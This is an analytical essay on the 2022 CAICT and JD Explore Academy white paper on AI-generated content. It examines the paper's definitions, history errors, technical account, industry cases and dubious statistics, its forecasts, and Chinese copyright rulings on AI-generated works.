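# The 2022 White Paper on AI-Generated Content by CAICT and JD Explore Academy

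## The white paper, its publishers and its definition of AI-generated content

The *White Paper on AI-Generated Content* (人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书, 2022) is a Chinese report by CAICT and JD Explore Academy on what most people now call generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a research institute under China's industry ministry. JD Explore Academy is the research arm of the e-commerce company JD.com. They published the white paper in September 2022, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it records how a state institute and a large retailer viewed the technology before most of the public had used it.

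The white paper has 54 pages and five chapters: history and definition, techniques, uses in industry, problems, and recommendations and forecasts. Its number, 202212, looks like a date but is probably a serial number. CAICT and XRMA's *元宇宙白皮书* (2023), a white paper on the metaverse (the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promising to build), is numbered 202312 but came out in November 2023, so each was presumably the twelfth white paper of its year.

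The two institutes released their white paper at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which ran from 1 to 3 September 2022. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2022), a co-host, gives the theme as "Intelligent Connectivity, Infinite Multiverse", whose Chinese version plays on the first character of the word for metaverse. TechNode's *Exploring WAIC 2022* (2022) describes a "Metaverse Core Exhibition" and reports that Qualcomm's chief executive told the opening ceremony that the metaverse could not do without AI.

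The launch took place at a forum on the industrial metaverse. According to ChainCatcher's *Nearly 200 organizations, including Huawei, Baidu, and Qualcomm, have joined*, which relays a Daily Economic News report, CAICT used the same forum to start work on a Virtual Reality and Metaverse Industry Alliance (XRMA), which co-published the 2023 paper. The law firm Han Kun, which joined that month, later put the membership at nearly 300. Presenting the white paper under the metaverse heading seems to have been a choice, because generative AI was already a separate topic in Shanghai. Ye (2022), who covered the closing ceremony for a local newspaper, lists it apart from "AI plus metaverse".

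### The publishers and their interests

The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington describes CAICT, in the *Original Source* listing that accompanies its translations of Chinese policy texts, as a "think tank" at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that frequently issues white papers on technical standards and new technologies. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), published in April, covered the whole field, from research breakthroughs to engineering and governance. The September paper covers one branch of that field, AI-generated content.

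White papers of this kind offer advice, which companies can ignore without breaking any rule. Each of the eight blocks of recommendations in chapter five accordingly opens with 建议 ("suggest"), and the preface ends with a request for criticism. China's binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, came from a group of agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. CAICT has influence because it is an adviser inside the ministry. It writes for officials as well as firms, which probably explains why the preface begins with a quotation from Xi Jinping on digital technology.

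JD.com announced JD Explore Academy at a conference in Beijing on 25 November 2020, with plans to hire leading scientists from around the world, according to China Banking News. Dacheng Tao, a specialist in machine learning and computer vision, became its director in 2021. JD.com's announcement, *Top AI Scholar Heads JD Explore Academy*, describes the job as exploring AI applications "that might drive JD.com's business in the future".

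Some of those applications were already in use. In *JD Cloud Aims to Accelerate Industrial AI*, a post on JD's blog, Liu (2022) reports that the company's Yanxi platform was generating marketing text for more than 3,000 product categories and subcategories, and that human checkers passed 95 per cent of it. Liu adds that JD's cloud division had proposed an "Industrial Metaverse" that year. Tao also spoke in Shanghai, where, according to the brokerage uSMART's *京東(09618.HK):冀用技術創新加速元宇宙與產業結合*, which quotes the news site The Paper, he hoped that new technology would help join the metaverse to industry faster.

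The white paper discusses work in which JD has a stake. Chapter two singles out the academy's own language model, Vega v1, for its first place on a benchmark table in June 2022. Tao co-wrote six of the 33 references, which is easy to miss because the list gives only the first author of each. In July 2022 another part of CAICT and the subsidiary JD Technology had already published a joint white paper on the digital economy of cities. Wang (2022), in *数实融合推动城市数字经济高质量发展*, reports that they released it at a JD event where the company also launched a service system for cities, and takes the description of that system from that white paper. Praise for a JD product, or for a line of research that Tao's group pursues, therefore needs a second source, although these ties don't make any particular statement false.

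### What the term covers

The White Paper on AI-Generated Content acknowledges that AIGC has no standard definition and uses two existing ones. The first, a Chinese definition, describes AIGC as the new mode of production, by software, that follows professionally generated content (PGC) and user-generated content (UGC). PGC is the work of newsrooms, studios and publishers, and UGC is what ordinary people post on platforms.

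CAICT and JD Explore Academy credit this definition to Chinese industry and academia at large and cite nobody. The phrase was already in circulation. Six weeks before the Shanghai conference, Lin (2022), in *李彦宏:未来十年,AIGC将颠覆内容生产行业*, quoted Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, calling AIGC a wholly new way of producing content after PGC and UGC. Li, who was promoting a business, forecast that within ten years AI would produce original content at a tenth of the cost and a hundred or a thousand times the speed. In Shanghai, TechNode reported, he said Baidu's AI-made videos already cost a tenth as much as human work. CAICT and JD Explore Academy may have taken the phrase from Li, or they and Li may both have picked it up from common usage. Either way, it began as a slogan about production costs, and no research supports the idea of a succession. They also qualify that idea in their closing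 forecast, where they look forward to the day when AIGC will no longer depend on PGC and UGC.

The White Paper on AI-Generated Content also gives a second definition. It equates AIGC with the terms used internationally, "AI-generated media" or "synthetic media", an umbrella term for the production, manipulation and modification of data or media using AI algorithms. This definition comes from the English Wikipedia article.

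The two definitions differ in scope. A successor to PGC and UGC would include only newly made content, while synthetic media also includes alterations to things people have already made, such as a swapped face in a finished television series. The white paper treats the terms as equivalent, which creates a very wide category that includes speech transcription, film restoration and automatic subtitles as well as poems and paintings. Its three levels of capability (content twinning, editing and creation) are similarly broad, since only creation is generation in the everyday sense. The wide definition also makes the technology's reach in 2022 seem greater than it was, because many of the working examples involve conversion or repair.

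The white paper's own definition combines three senses of AIGC: a class of content, distinguished by who or what produced it; a way of producing content; and a set of techniques for producing content automatically. Different practical questions concern different senses. Whether a machine-written article has copyright is a question about content, while the effect of cheap automatic writing on a newsroom is a question about a way of producing it. A biased algorithm is a fault in a technique, whatever happens to its output.

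The white paper says it will deal mainly with the techniques. This is true of chapter two, which fills about 19 of the 54 pages. Chapter three covers ways of working in the media, retail and film, and chapter four covers copyright, false information and the failings of companies. The paper does not indicate that the sense of "AI-generated content" has changed in these chapters.

### The shortage of content and the metaverse

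The White Paper on AI-Generated Content (AIGC) bases its case for automatic content on both supply and demand. On the supply side, early programs were limited to fixed rules and templates until deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) removed those limits. On the demand side, the digital economy was merging with the physical one, and Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance were turning their platforms towards the metaverse, so people would want more digital content and richer kinds of it. Making content takes imagination, manufacturing capacity and knowledge, and limited human manufacturing capacity creates a bottleneck that AIGC relieves at low marginal cost.

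In the white paper's account, the metaverse is the largest source of demand for AIGC. The paper calls the metaverse the "ultimate" carrier for the fusion of the digital and the real, and predicts that AIGC will fill it by quickly copying the physical world and then creating without limit. The start of chapter three adds the pandemic as another source of demand.

The white paper gives no figures to support any of these steps. It does not measure how much content people wanted, how much existing producers made, or the size of the shortfall. Each step is plausible, and the premise about manufacturing capacity has proved sound, but the paper offers no evidence for a shortage in 2022 or for the explosive growth it attributes to the metaverse. Figures from the conference are weak evidence against that growth. Ye gives 370,000 online visits to its metaverse exhibition and 638 million online views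 of its coverage, or about one visit for every 1,700 views. These are promotional counts of different things, and a trade fair is a poor sample, but ordinary video clearly had the larger audience. Fourteen months later, CAICT and XRMA described the metaverse as being in a period of preparation that would last until 2030.

The case for AIGC still holds without the metaverse, its main intended use, because shops, broadcasters and offices already had uses for cheap text and pictures. But because of the metaverse, the White Paper on AI-Generated Content gives more attention to digital humans, three-dimensional models and virtual showrooms than to a text box where a person types a question.

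### The three-period history

The white paper opens with four pages of history, divided into three periods. From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, AIGC was limited to small experiments. The white paper lists the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson composed by computer; ELIZA, a conversation program of 1966 that picked out keywords and rearranged them into replies; and Tangora, IBM's voice-controlled typewriter of the 1980s, which had a vocabulary of about 20,000 words. Governments then cut their funding because costs were high and commercial returns were poor.

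In the second period, up to the mid-2010s, the technology moved slowly from experiment to practical use. Deep learning made a breakthrough in 2006, processors improved and the internet supplied training data, but weak algorithms still limited creative work. The White Paper's examples are the novel *1 the Road*, which it dates to 2007, and an automatic interpreter Microsoft showed in 2012 that turned spoken English into spoken Chinese.

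The third period starts in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real data, so that each improves in response to the other. Later examples are a book of poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice in 2017, Nvidia's StyleGAN pictures in 2018, DeepMind's video model DVD-GAN in 2019, and OpenAI's image generators DALL-E and DALL-E 2.

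The four pages are weak evidence. They have no references, and the accompanying timeline lists CAICT itself as its source. Some of the timeline's entries are wrong.

The white paper makes a serious dating error with *1 the Road*, placing it ten years too early. Ross Goodwin drove from New York to New Orleans in March 2017 with a camera, a microphone and a positioning device connected to a neural network, which wrote the text during the trip. The Paris publisher Jean Boîte released the book in 2018. The error weakens the white paper's argument, which uses the novel's spelling mistakes, empty phrasing and lack of logic to show how limited AIGC was before the deep-learning boom, even though Goodwin's program was itself a product of deep learning. The novel belongs in the third period, among the examples of output that people can barely tell from human work, and its flaws count against the claim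 that quality rose across the board after 2014. The error could have been noticed from chapter three, which dates *Sunspring*, a film script written by another of Goodwin's programs, to 2016.

The white paper names Joseph Weizenbaum and Kenneth Colby as the developers of ELIZA, but Weizenbaum published the program in January 1966 under his name alone. Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, took an interest in computer therapy in the same years and is known for a different program, PARRY, which dates from 1972 and imitated a patient with paranoia. This mistake does not affect the white paper's argument, and neither does a third, which is to call the portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018 the first AI artwork ever sold. A San Francisco gallery had auctioned pictures made with Google's DeepDream software in 2016.

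The choice of examples matters more than the small errors. Tangora and the Microsoft interpreter converted speech into another form and created nothing, so they belong in the history only under the "synthetic media" definition. The account of the third period ends with image generation and mentions no large language model, although GPT-3 had been available since 2020 and the paper that introduced it is in the reference list. Chapter two is better supported. There the white paper replaces the three periods with a simpler division, before and after deep learning, and cites published papers to support it.

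### The English excerpt

The CSIS translation, CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper [Excerpt]*, gives readers without Chinese only part of the white paper. It begins at chapter three, omitting the definition, the history with its errors, and the entire technical chapter, which is the white paper's stated main concern. The CSIS editors' introduction describes the white paper as focused on the consumer experience in e-commerce, film and television, and news, which is fair for chapter three but misleading about the rest. The introduction also names only CAICT, so readers don't learn from it that JD, a retailer, helped write the pages on retail.

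The White Paper on AI-Generated Content relies on machine-learning papers, Chinese journal articles, mostly unsourced company examples, laws and policy documents, two court rulings on copyright, and forecasts from the consultancy Gartner across its five chapters. Much of the remaining text is argument without data.

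## Capabilities and industry uses: published research and company cases

The white paper cites machine-learning papers only in chapter two, which has 25 of its 33 references. CAICT and JD Explore Academy use them to explain how software came to produce convincing pictures and text. The outline is sound, though it gives a lot of space to methods that newer ones were already overtaking.

### How the white paper explains generation

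Early programs could use rules and templates to draw a pleasing curve from a set of equations or match a new question against stored answers. A neural network instead learns from examples. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, and gradient descent reduces that distance by adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in small steps. The white paper dates the deep-learning era from 2012, when AlexNet, a network that could label images but not generate them, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 10.8 percentage points below the runner-up's.

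The variational autoencoder, introduced in 2013, can generate new pictures. One network, the encoder, reduces each training picture to a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from that list. For each number, the encoder supplies a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is noise from a standard normal distribution. This way of writing the draw, called the "reparameterisation trick", confines the randomness to ε, so gradient descent can still adjust μ and σ. Training also penalises the encoder for producing distributions far from the standard normal. After training, a user can draw a new z from the standard normal and decode it, without the encoder, into a picture that was not in the training data. CAICT and JD Explore Academy credit the method with the first fairly stable generation of new images, at low resolution.

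Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which open the white paper's third period, arrived a year later and replaced the rebuilding task with a contest between two networks. The generator produces samples from random noise, and the discriminator estimates the probability that each sample it receives is real. Training pushes the discriminator towards high estimates for real samples and low ones for generated samples, and pushes the generator to raise the estimates for its own output. Ideally, the discriminator ends up estimating one half for every sample because it can no longer tell real from generated. The white paper attributes a large gain in sharpness and realism to this contest. It omits the well-known drawbacks: training is often unstable, and a generator may settle on a handful of outputs that reliably fool the discriminator.

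The biggest gap in the white paper's technical account is diffusion models, which it mentions only briefly in a list with reinforcement learning and flow models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from a picture a little at a time, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. DALL-E 2, which the white paper showcases a few pages later, works this way.

### Large models and JD's Vega v1

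The rest of the explanation is that networks grew from tens of thousands of parameters to hundreds of billions, helped by the transformer, a design that relates every part of an input to every other part. Developers train such a model on a large amount of unlabelled data, then adapt it to a particular task with a few labelled examples. The white paper separately describes vision models, which it associates with perception; language models, which it associates with cognition; and multimodal models, which link the two.

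JD's own research is prominent here. Dacheng Tao co-wrote six of the references, including four of the five papers on the newer vision models. The references are also misnumbered, so the number beside Swin Transformer, a Microsoft design, leads to a paper on ViTAE, a model from Tao's group.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy report that training time for language models had grown from tens of days to several hundred thousand days, measured on a single V100 graphics processor, for ever smaller gains. They offer JD's Vega v1 as an example of a more efficient approach. In June 2022, Vega v1 led the GLUE benchmark, a public set of nine tests of English comprehension.

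Vega v1 did rank first, but only narrowly. In JD's technical report on the model, *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) give its score on 1 January 2022 as 91.3, compared with 91.2 for the runner-up and 87.1 for the human baseline. It led or shared the lead on four of the nine tasks. The claim that training was economical also has some support. The first and longer phase took 320 A100 processors about 20 days, or 6,400 processor-days. That is far below several hundred thousand V100 processor-days, although an A100 is faster than a V100.

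However, Vega v1 is an "encoder-only" model, which classifies text rather than writing it, for example by judging whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. To train it, Zhong and colleagues shuffled 10 per cent of the words or word fragments in each sentence, replaced another 5 per cent with random ones, and had the model identify which were out of place. They call the result "discriminative", a term usually contrasted with "generative". Its first place on GLUE is therefore good evidence of JD's skill in language processing, but tells us almost nothing about AI-generated content. GPT-3, which does write text, appears in the same pages mainly to show how large models had become.

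The White Paper on AI-Generated Content covers multimodal models most enthusiastically. These models place text and images in a shared numerical space, where a caption lies close to the picture it describes. This makes it possible to search for pictures with words and to turn one kind of data into another. The paper's main example is an OpenAI demonstration in which DALL-E 2 adds a corgi to a photograph of a room. The program paints a lifelike dog when asked to put the corgi on the sofa, but matches the style of the framed picture when asked to put it inside a frame on the wall.

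CAICT and JD Explore Academy infer from examples like this that a model which handles several kinds of data well has a deep understanding of the physical world, and that multimodal generation is an important step towards artificial general intelligence. The example is too weak to support these conclusions, because OpenAI chose the pictures and nobody reports how many attempts failed. A program trained on many framed paintings could also match the style by association alone, without representing how rooms or dogs behave.

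### Twinning, editing and creation

The white paper sorts these techniques into three levels of capability, according to what they do with real-world material. Content twinning copies the real world into digital form and repairs or converts the copy. In one example, software takes visitors' photographs of a landmark, filters out the passers-by and the weather, and builds a three-dimensional view. Content editing changes something specific in existing material. To make a face older without changing anything else, for example, a model has to separate qualities that are mixed together in the data, such as the person's identity, the lighting and the camera angle. Content creation produces new material without working from a particular original.

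Programs create in two ways, by imitating existing works or by combining concepts. An imitative program studies many works of one type and makes another. For example, the program behind the portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 learned from about 15,000 portraits of the 14th to 20th centuries. A program that works with concepts learns from a much wider range of captioned material and combines ideas that rarely or never occur together, such as a chair made of avocado. This is the most useful distinction in the chapter, because it explains why DALL-E was a bigger change than another increase in sharpness. A system that takes instructions in words is not limited to one type of work, such as portraits, so it can serve people whose wishes its developers never anticipated. Systems of this kind were the ones that reached the general public.

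CAICT and JD Explore Academy are less careful in their claims about quality. They write that the Christie's portrait passed a "visual Turing test", with most people unable to tell it from an artist's work, but they cite no test. They also report that Baidu sold more than 8,700 AI paintings in 24 hours for over 170,000 yuan. The paintings sold for about 20 yuan each, so the sale is better evidence of curiosity than of artistic standing.

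### The company cases

Chapter three moves from research papers to companies, and the evidence is thinner. Its 12 or so pages mention dozens of products and cite six Chinese journal articles, mostly commentary on AI in the media, film or retail. Many of the figures have no reference.

The fastest reported times come from news agencies. According to CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a robot at China's earthquake network wrote and issued a report within seven seconds of the 2017 Jiuzhaigou earthquake. CGTN's *Robot 'editor' reports about Jiuzhaigou quake 25 secs after disaster hit* gives 25 seconds, for a text of 540 characters with four maps. Even the 25 seconds may be the time the robot spent writing, not the delay after the earthquake. Chengdu Business Daily (2016) reported that when the network tested the system in May 2016, the earthquake struck at 10:14 and the robot wrote its 560-character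 article at 10:23. A note at the end of the article gave the time taken as six seconds, although readers had waited nine minutes.

Either way, the robot was quick, and a template suits a bulletin made of magnitudes, coordinates and population figures, though chapter two describes templates as superseded technology. But automated reports can also spread errors quickly when the data are wrong. The white paper praises Quakebot, the *Los Angeles Times* program, for a three-minute report in 2014 but doesn't mention its mistake in June 2017, when it announced a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara that had happened in 1925. The US Geological Survey had sent out a faulty alert.

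Film has the most varied cases. The white paper reports that a state film-production base and a university built an image-processing system that restored a film in a quarter of the usual time at half the cost. It also reports that IBM's Watson analyzed about a hundred thriller trailers and picked six minutes of suitable shots from the film *Morgan*, which cut the work on a trailer from about a month to 24 hours. Both savings are plausible, but the white paper gives no source for either, and it doesn't describe the restored film, its damage or the manual process the system replaced. It does say that production staff had to rework the trailer result. Under the white paper's own scheme, Watson's work counts as editing because it selected from footage that people had shot.

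Some examples involve hardly any AI. The white paper says AI generated many of the sets for the 2017 series *Detective Samoyeds*. But it describes staff gathering material, effects artists modelling the scenes, and actors performing in front of a green screen, which is ordinary visual-effects work, perhaps with some automatic help in cutting out the actors. The virtual singer Luo Tianyi has more than 10,000 songs, but musicians and fans wrote them and the software supplied the voice. The white paper also includes Gucci's exhibition and Nike's virtual world on the games platform Roblox, without indicating that AI built either.

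The white paper's e-commerce section covers three-dimensional models, virtual showrooms and digital humans who sell goods on live video. Although a reader would expect JD to know this field best, the leading case is from its rival Alibaba, and JD's own products are absent. The section also omits the writing of product descriptions, which JD's Yanxi platform was already doing for thousands of categories. L'Oréal, Philips and the cosmetics brand Perfect Diary used digital hosts for nearly nine hours from midnight, while their human presenters were off. The white paper argues that digital hosts are also safer for a brand because they can't cause a scandal. It gives viewing figures for only one promotion, in which the cartoon mascots of the appliance maker Haier drew ten million plays, and gives no sales figures for any of these cases.

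CAICT and JD Explore Academy list Uniqlo, Adidas, Gucci, IKEA and others as examples of virtual try-on, in which a customer sees shoes, watches or furniture on a screen as if worn or in place. They acknowledge that the three-dimensional models were still made by traditional manual work. The examples therefore show that shops wanted such models, but producing them automatically was still a hope.

The white paper also misdates Buy+, Alibaba's virtual-reality shopping project. It says Alibaba first showed the project in July 2021, but Alibaba had already shown it in 2016. The later date makes Buy+ look like part of the metaverse boom, when it came from an earlier period of enthusiasm for headsets.

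The white paper gives other industries about a page. Its examples are videos in which historical figures address pupils, digital customer-service staff for banks, sharper medical images, and engineering designs that take minutes instead of thousands of hours. The engineering example would be the most valuable saving in the chapter, but the white paper names no project and cites no source for it. It reports no withdrawn products or unprofitable trials in any industry.

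### Tmall's 70 per cent

Alibaba opened a 3D home-furnishing mall on its shopping site Tmall in April 2021. In discussing the mall, CAICT and JD Explore Academy write that 3D shopping has an average conversion rate of 70 per cent, an improvement of nine times on the industry average. A conversion rate is normally the share of visits or clicks that end in a purchase.

The claim implies an average of either 7 per cent or about 7.8 per cent, depending on how the Chinese phrase 提升了9倍 is read. It can mean that the rate rose by nine times the average (70 ÷ 10) or, loosely, that it reached nine times the average (70 ÷ 9). CSIS's translation of CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*, which uses "9 times higher", has the same ambiguity.

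Both are high for online shopping in China. *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), a study by Alibaba engineers, used logs from the recommendation system of Taobao, Tmall's sister site. The logs contain 324 million clicks and 1.774 million purchases, a rate of 0.55 per cent. *Tmall Conversion Rate & Transaction KPIs*, by the market-data company ECDB, puts Tmall's rate at 2.3 per cent of visits in 2025. The Taobao rate is per click on recommended goods and the Tmall rate is per visit to the site, and neither is specific to furniture. Still, furniture is expensive and people buy it rarely, so there is little reason to expect an average three times ECDB's figure or thirteen times Taobao's.

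The 70 per cent figure is even harder to believe as a purchase rate. The white paper adds that the average order was worth over 200 per cent more than in "normal guided transactions", or more than three times as much. If both statements were true of purchases, each visitor to the 3D mall would have brought in at least 27 times as much money as an ordinary visitor, and Alibaba would probably have switched all its furniture listings from flat photographs to 3D.

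Perhaps "conversion" meant something less than a purchase, such as clicking from a showroom to a product page. A rate of 70 per cent would then be quite possible, but it would be weak evidence of sales. Someone who opens a 3D furniture showroom is also probably furnishing a home already, and would buy more than the average visitor however the products were displayed. To isolate the effect of the display, Alibaba would have had to show 3D and flat versions to similar shoppers at random, and the white paper mentions no such trial.

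It also gives no source beyond "data show". The nearest reference, in the next sentence, is a journal article from 2020, before the mall opened. *Alibaba News Roundup*, on Alibaba's own news site Alizila, announced the launch with over 10,000 showrooms and free design tools, but gave no conversion rate. Alibaba's later claims were much smaller. Alizila's *Alibaba Embraces Metaverse with Extended Reality, 3D and Virtual Influencers During 11.11* reported that luxury goods with 3D and augmented-reality features had double-digit sales growth over the year (2022, according to China Daily) and that shoppers looked at them for twice as long. Those figures also lack a control group, but better product pictures might produce gains like these. The 70 per cent figure shouldn't be used as evidence of anything, least of all about generative AI, because even a real rise would have reflected the appeal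 of 3D display, however the models were made.

### The forecasts

In September 2022 the two institutes thought poorly of the text that companies were generating. Chapter four describes firms that simply fill in templates, which makes their text monotonous and leaves it with little feeling. This is hard to square with chapter one, which says deep learning has completely broken the hold of templates. Both statements were partly true, because research models could already write flexibly while newsroom software was still filling in templates.

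CAICT and JD Explore Academy didn't foresee how soon the research models would become the product. Chapter two of the white paper lists dialogue as one of several things a language model can generate, and chapter three gives customer-service figures for banks. The paper doesn't describe a general assistant that answers questions, drafts letters and explains a contract, but ChatGPT hadn't appeared yet. The omission of programming is harder to excuse, because GitHub had put its coding assistant Copilot on general sale in June 2022. However, a survey organised around media, shops, film and entertainment had no obvious place for Copilot.

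Chapter five of the white paper predicts that AIGC will move from mainly assisting people to mainly creating on its own. In art, music and screenwriting, its output would reach a human standard and go to market without anyone improving it. The forecast has no date, so it is hard to fault, but its general direction was right. By 2026 people routinely used software that turned a short request into a finished picture, song or working program. The clearest progress towards independent work came in software development, which the white paper had left out. The models of 2025 and 2026 still depended on enormous quantities of human writing and pictures for training, even where developers added machine-made data. The evidence also doesn't support calling AIGC "mainly" autonomous in professional film or journalism, where people still choose, check and revise.

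The white paper treats digital humans as an important product line and the best vehicle for a self-generating metaverse, but they turned out to be less central than a plain text box. The institutes were more cautious about video, and judged it better. They saw a great deal of room for improvement, and video generation advanced markedly in the following years.

Only two forecasts have a deadline, and both come from Gartner. One is that AI will generate 10 per cent of all data by 2025, up from less than 1 per cent. The white paper gives no unit, so the end of 2025 passed without settling whether the forecast was right. The world's data, measured in bytes, consist largely of video, sensor readings and machine logs, so even a vast amount of generated text would be a tiny share. AI's share could be many times larger if the measure were the number of new articles or pictures. The forecast also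 fits its context poorly, because CAICT and JD Explore Academy use it to support the idea of artificial training data for models that need large amounts of it, and such data are a small part of "all data".

Gartner also forecast that by 2025 more than 30 per cent of new drugs and materials would be discovered with generative AI. This was never likely for medicines that reach patients. A medicine usually takes ten years or more to get from discovery to approval, so most of those approved in 2025 began before generative methods were in wide use. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring and one of the most advanced drugs designed with generative AI, had only reached mid-stage trials that year. The target would be easy to reach if it counted every molecule or crystal that a program proposes, since a computer can suggest thousands of structures a day without a laboratory making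 any of them.

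## The risks: court rulings and arguments about misuse

Chapter four of the white paper covers the problems of AI-generated content in about five pages. CAICT and JD Explore Academy sort the problems into three groups: immature technology, companies of uneven competence, and rules that have fallen behind. The chapter's only footnote cites an article about copyright on the Cyberspace Administration of China's website. Copyright is also the only risk the two institutes illustrate with cases. For the other risks, they offer arguments but no incidents or figures.

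### Technology, companies and rules

The first complaint about the technology is that models are opaque. Developers can't readily see why a model produced a particular output, so outsiders have little chance of correcting its mistakes. Models are also fragile. A model that did well on a test set may reach wrong conclusions when its input contains a little random noise, especially if it was trained on too few examples. Its performance may also drift as new data arrive from the internet. A model trained on biased data will reproduce that bias in whatever it generates.

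These were familiar faults of machine learning in 2022, and the institutes say little about how they appear in generated content. The phrase "wrong conclusions" describes the errors of programs that classify things. The institutes could easily have found an example of biased output, since OpenAI had warned in April 2022 that DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men when asked for a lawyer.

The White Paper's criticism of companies starts with content moderation, which usually means a software filter followed by human checkers. The filter raises many false alarms, partly because people who trade in banned material keep changing its form. Companies therefore need human checkers, but they mostly hire them through contractors, whose quality varies and who share no common standard. The institutes add that companies put their own profits before spending on security, and that many can't yet predict risks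 or respond to them. They believe rich, long-established firms are more likely to protect their systems well. Small newcomers release products before they can manage them, which creates what the English version of CAICT's text calls a "hotbed" for plagiarism, infringement, fakery and malicious marketing.

Small firms may spend less on security, but the institutes name no such firm and give no error rates or incident counts by company size. The conclusion also suits JD, a large company. Large companies had already concerned regulators, who in March 2021 called in 11 firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over voice-based social apps and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or pictures of real people).

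Malicious marketing did become a problem. Li Jian, a judge at the Supreme People's Court, said in September 2026 that disputes over unfair competition using AI had grown in the previous two years. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026), Li described sellers who used generated text, videos and virtual people to fake traffic and good reviews, and who advertised with face-swapped science videos. His account is about sellers who misuse AI tools, and it doesn't show that small AI developers are to blame.

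The white paper makes three complaints about rules: the state's policies to support the industry still need to be carried out, it is unclear whether AI-generated work has copyright, and realistic fakes are hard to police. The first is more a request for help than a risk.

### The two copyright rulings

China's Copyright Law protects "works". The institutes argue that a work must be created by an author, and that only persons who can hold rights and bear duties and responsibility are subjects of the law. Software can't do this, so they conclude that whatever it makes by itself has no author and is not a work. They write that a 2019 judgment of the Beijing Internet Court supports this view, but that a court in Shenzhen's Nanshan district then protected an article written by AI. They attribute this reversal to vague legal concepts.

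In the Beijing case, a law firm sued Baidu because an article on the firm's study of film-industry lawsuits had appeared on Baidu's publishing platform without permission. Baidu replied that a legal database had generated the article automatically. The judges had the parties run the database's "visualisation" function in front of them and compared the output with the article. The Beijing Internet Court found in *Civil Judgment (2018) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 239* that the two texts differed almost completely, so the firm had written its own and held copyright in it. The court ordered Baidu to apologise and pay 1,560 yuan. It did not protect the firm's 15 charts, because anyone who put the same data into the same software would get the same charts.

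The institutes rely on the passage about the database's own reports, which nobody had copied. The judges accepted that such a report showed some originality but held that only a natural person can create a work. The developer had not chosen the search terms and the user had only typed them in, so neither had expressed thoughts or feelings in the report. The judges still gave the user an interest in the report, so that people would have a reason to circulate such reports, but barred the user from signing it as author.

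The Shenzhen case concerned a stock-market report that Tencent's Dreamwriter software produced within two minutes of the market's close on 20 August 2018. Another company, Yingxun, republished it the same day. According to a summary by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the court found that a Tencent team had prepared the data, set the conditions that would trigger an article, chosen the templates and the body of sample text, and trained the proofreading algorithm. The court treated these choices as part of the creation, although the team had made them before the software wrote anything, and awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan.

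The plaintiff won in both cases, and both courts looked for a human author. Zhou, a Supreme People's Court judge, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Protection* that the Nanshan court "did not break the general legal rule" that a work must come from human intellectual effort. Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, likewise concludes that both courts protected writing that people had produced with AI's assistance. Neither court could have reversed the other, because both were courts of first instance in different cities. The Nanshan court ruled on 24 December 2019, eight months after the Beijing court, although the white paper dates the Nanshan case to 2020.

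The courts still disagreed on a narrower point. The Beijing judges gave the database's developer no credit for the rules and templates behind its reports, while the Nanshan judges gave Tencent's team credit for choosing templates. The two rulings can be reconciled, since Tencent's team set up Dreamwriter to write a particular kind of article and the database company didn't know what its customers would search for. But the cases left it unclear how much preparation counts as writing.

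The institutes also worry, in their discussion of copyright, that mass imitation by AI may "dilute" the originality of existing authors. They cite no support for this, and the legal meaning is unclear, because a work doesn't become less original when others imitate it. They may have meant that cheap imitations would take an author's customers, or that a program might reproduce parts of the works it had learned from. Both are serious complaints, and the courts soon had to deal with the second.

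### Chinese courts since 2023

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld copyright in an AI-generated image, as China Justice Observer's *Landmark Ruling* (2024) reports. The plaintiff, Li, had made a portrait of a young woman at dusk with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The defendant, Liu, used it to illustrate a post and cropped out Li's watermark. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of its AI cases, says that Li had chosen the model, written instructions on what to include and what to avoid, set the parameters, and adjusted the result to taste. The court tested the software and found that changing a single instruction or parameter produced a different picture. The same court had earlier refused authorship to a person who typed keywords to generate a report. Li's choices shaped the picture in a way that the keywords had not shaped the report, which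 explains the different outcome.

Other courts have been divided, and the test has become stricter, with much now depending on whether the user kept records. According to the legal directory Global Law Experts, a court in Changshu protected an AI image in March 2025 because its maker had worked on the prompts, chosen among several outputs and edited the result. Asia Business Daily's *"AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* reports that a court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused protection to images made by prompts alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, report that in September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court ruled against a plaintiff who lacked complete records of how the image was made. The law firm SLW, writing about a Beijing ruling that survived an appeal, says a claimant must show the thinking behind the image, the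 prompts, and the selection and changes that followed.

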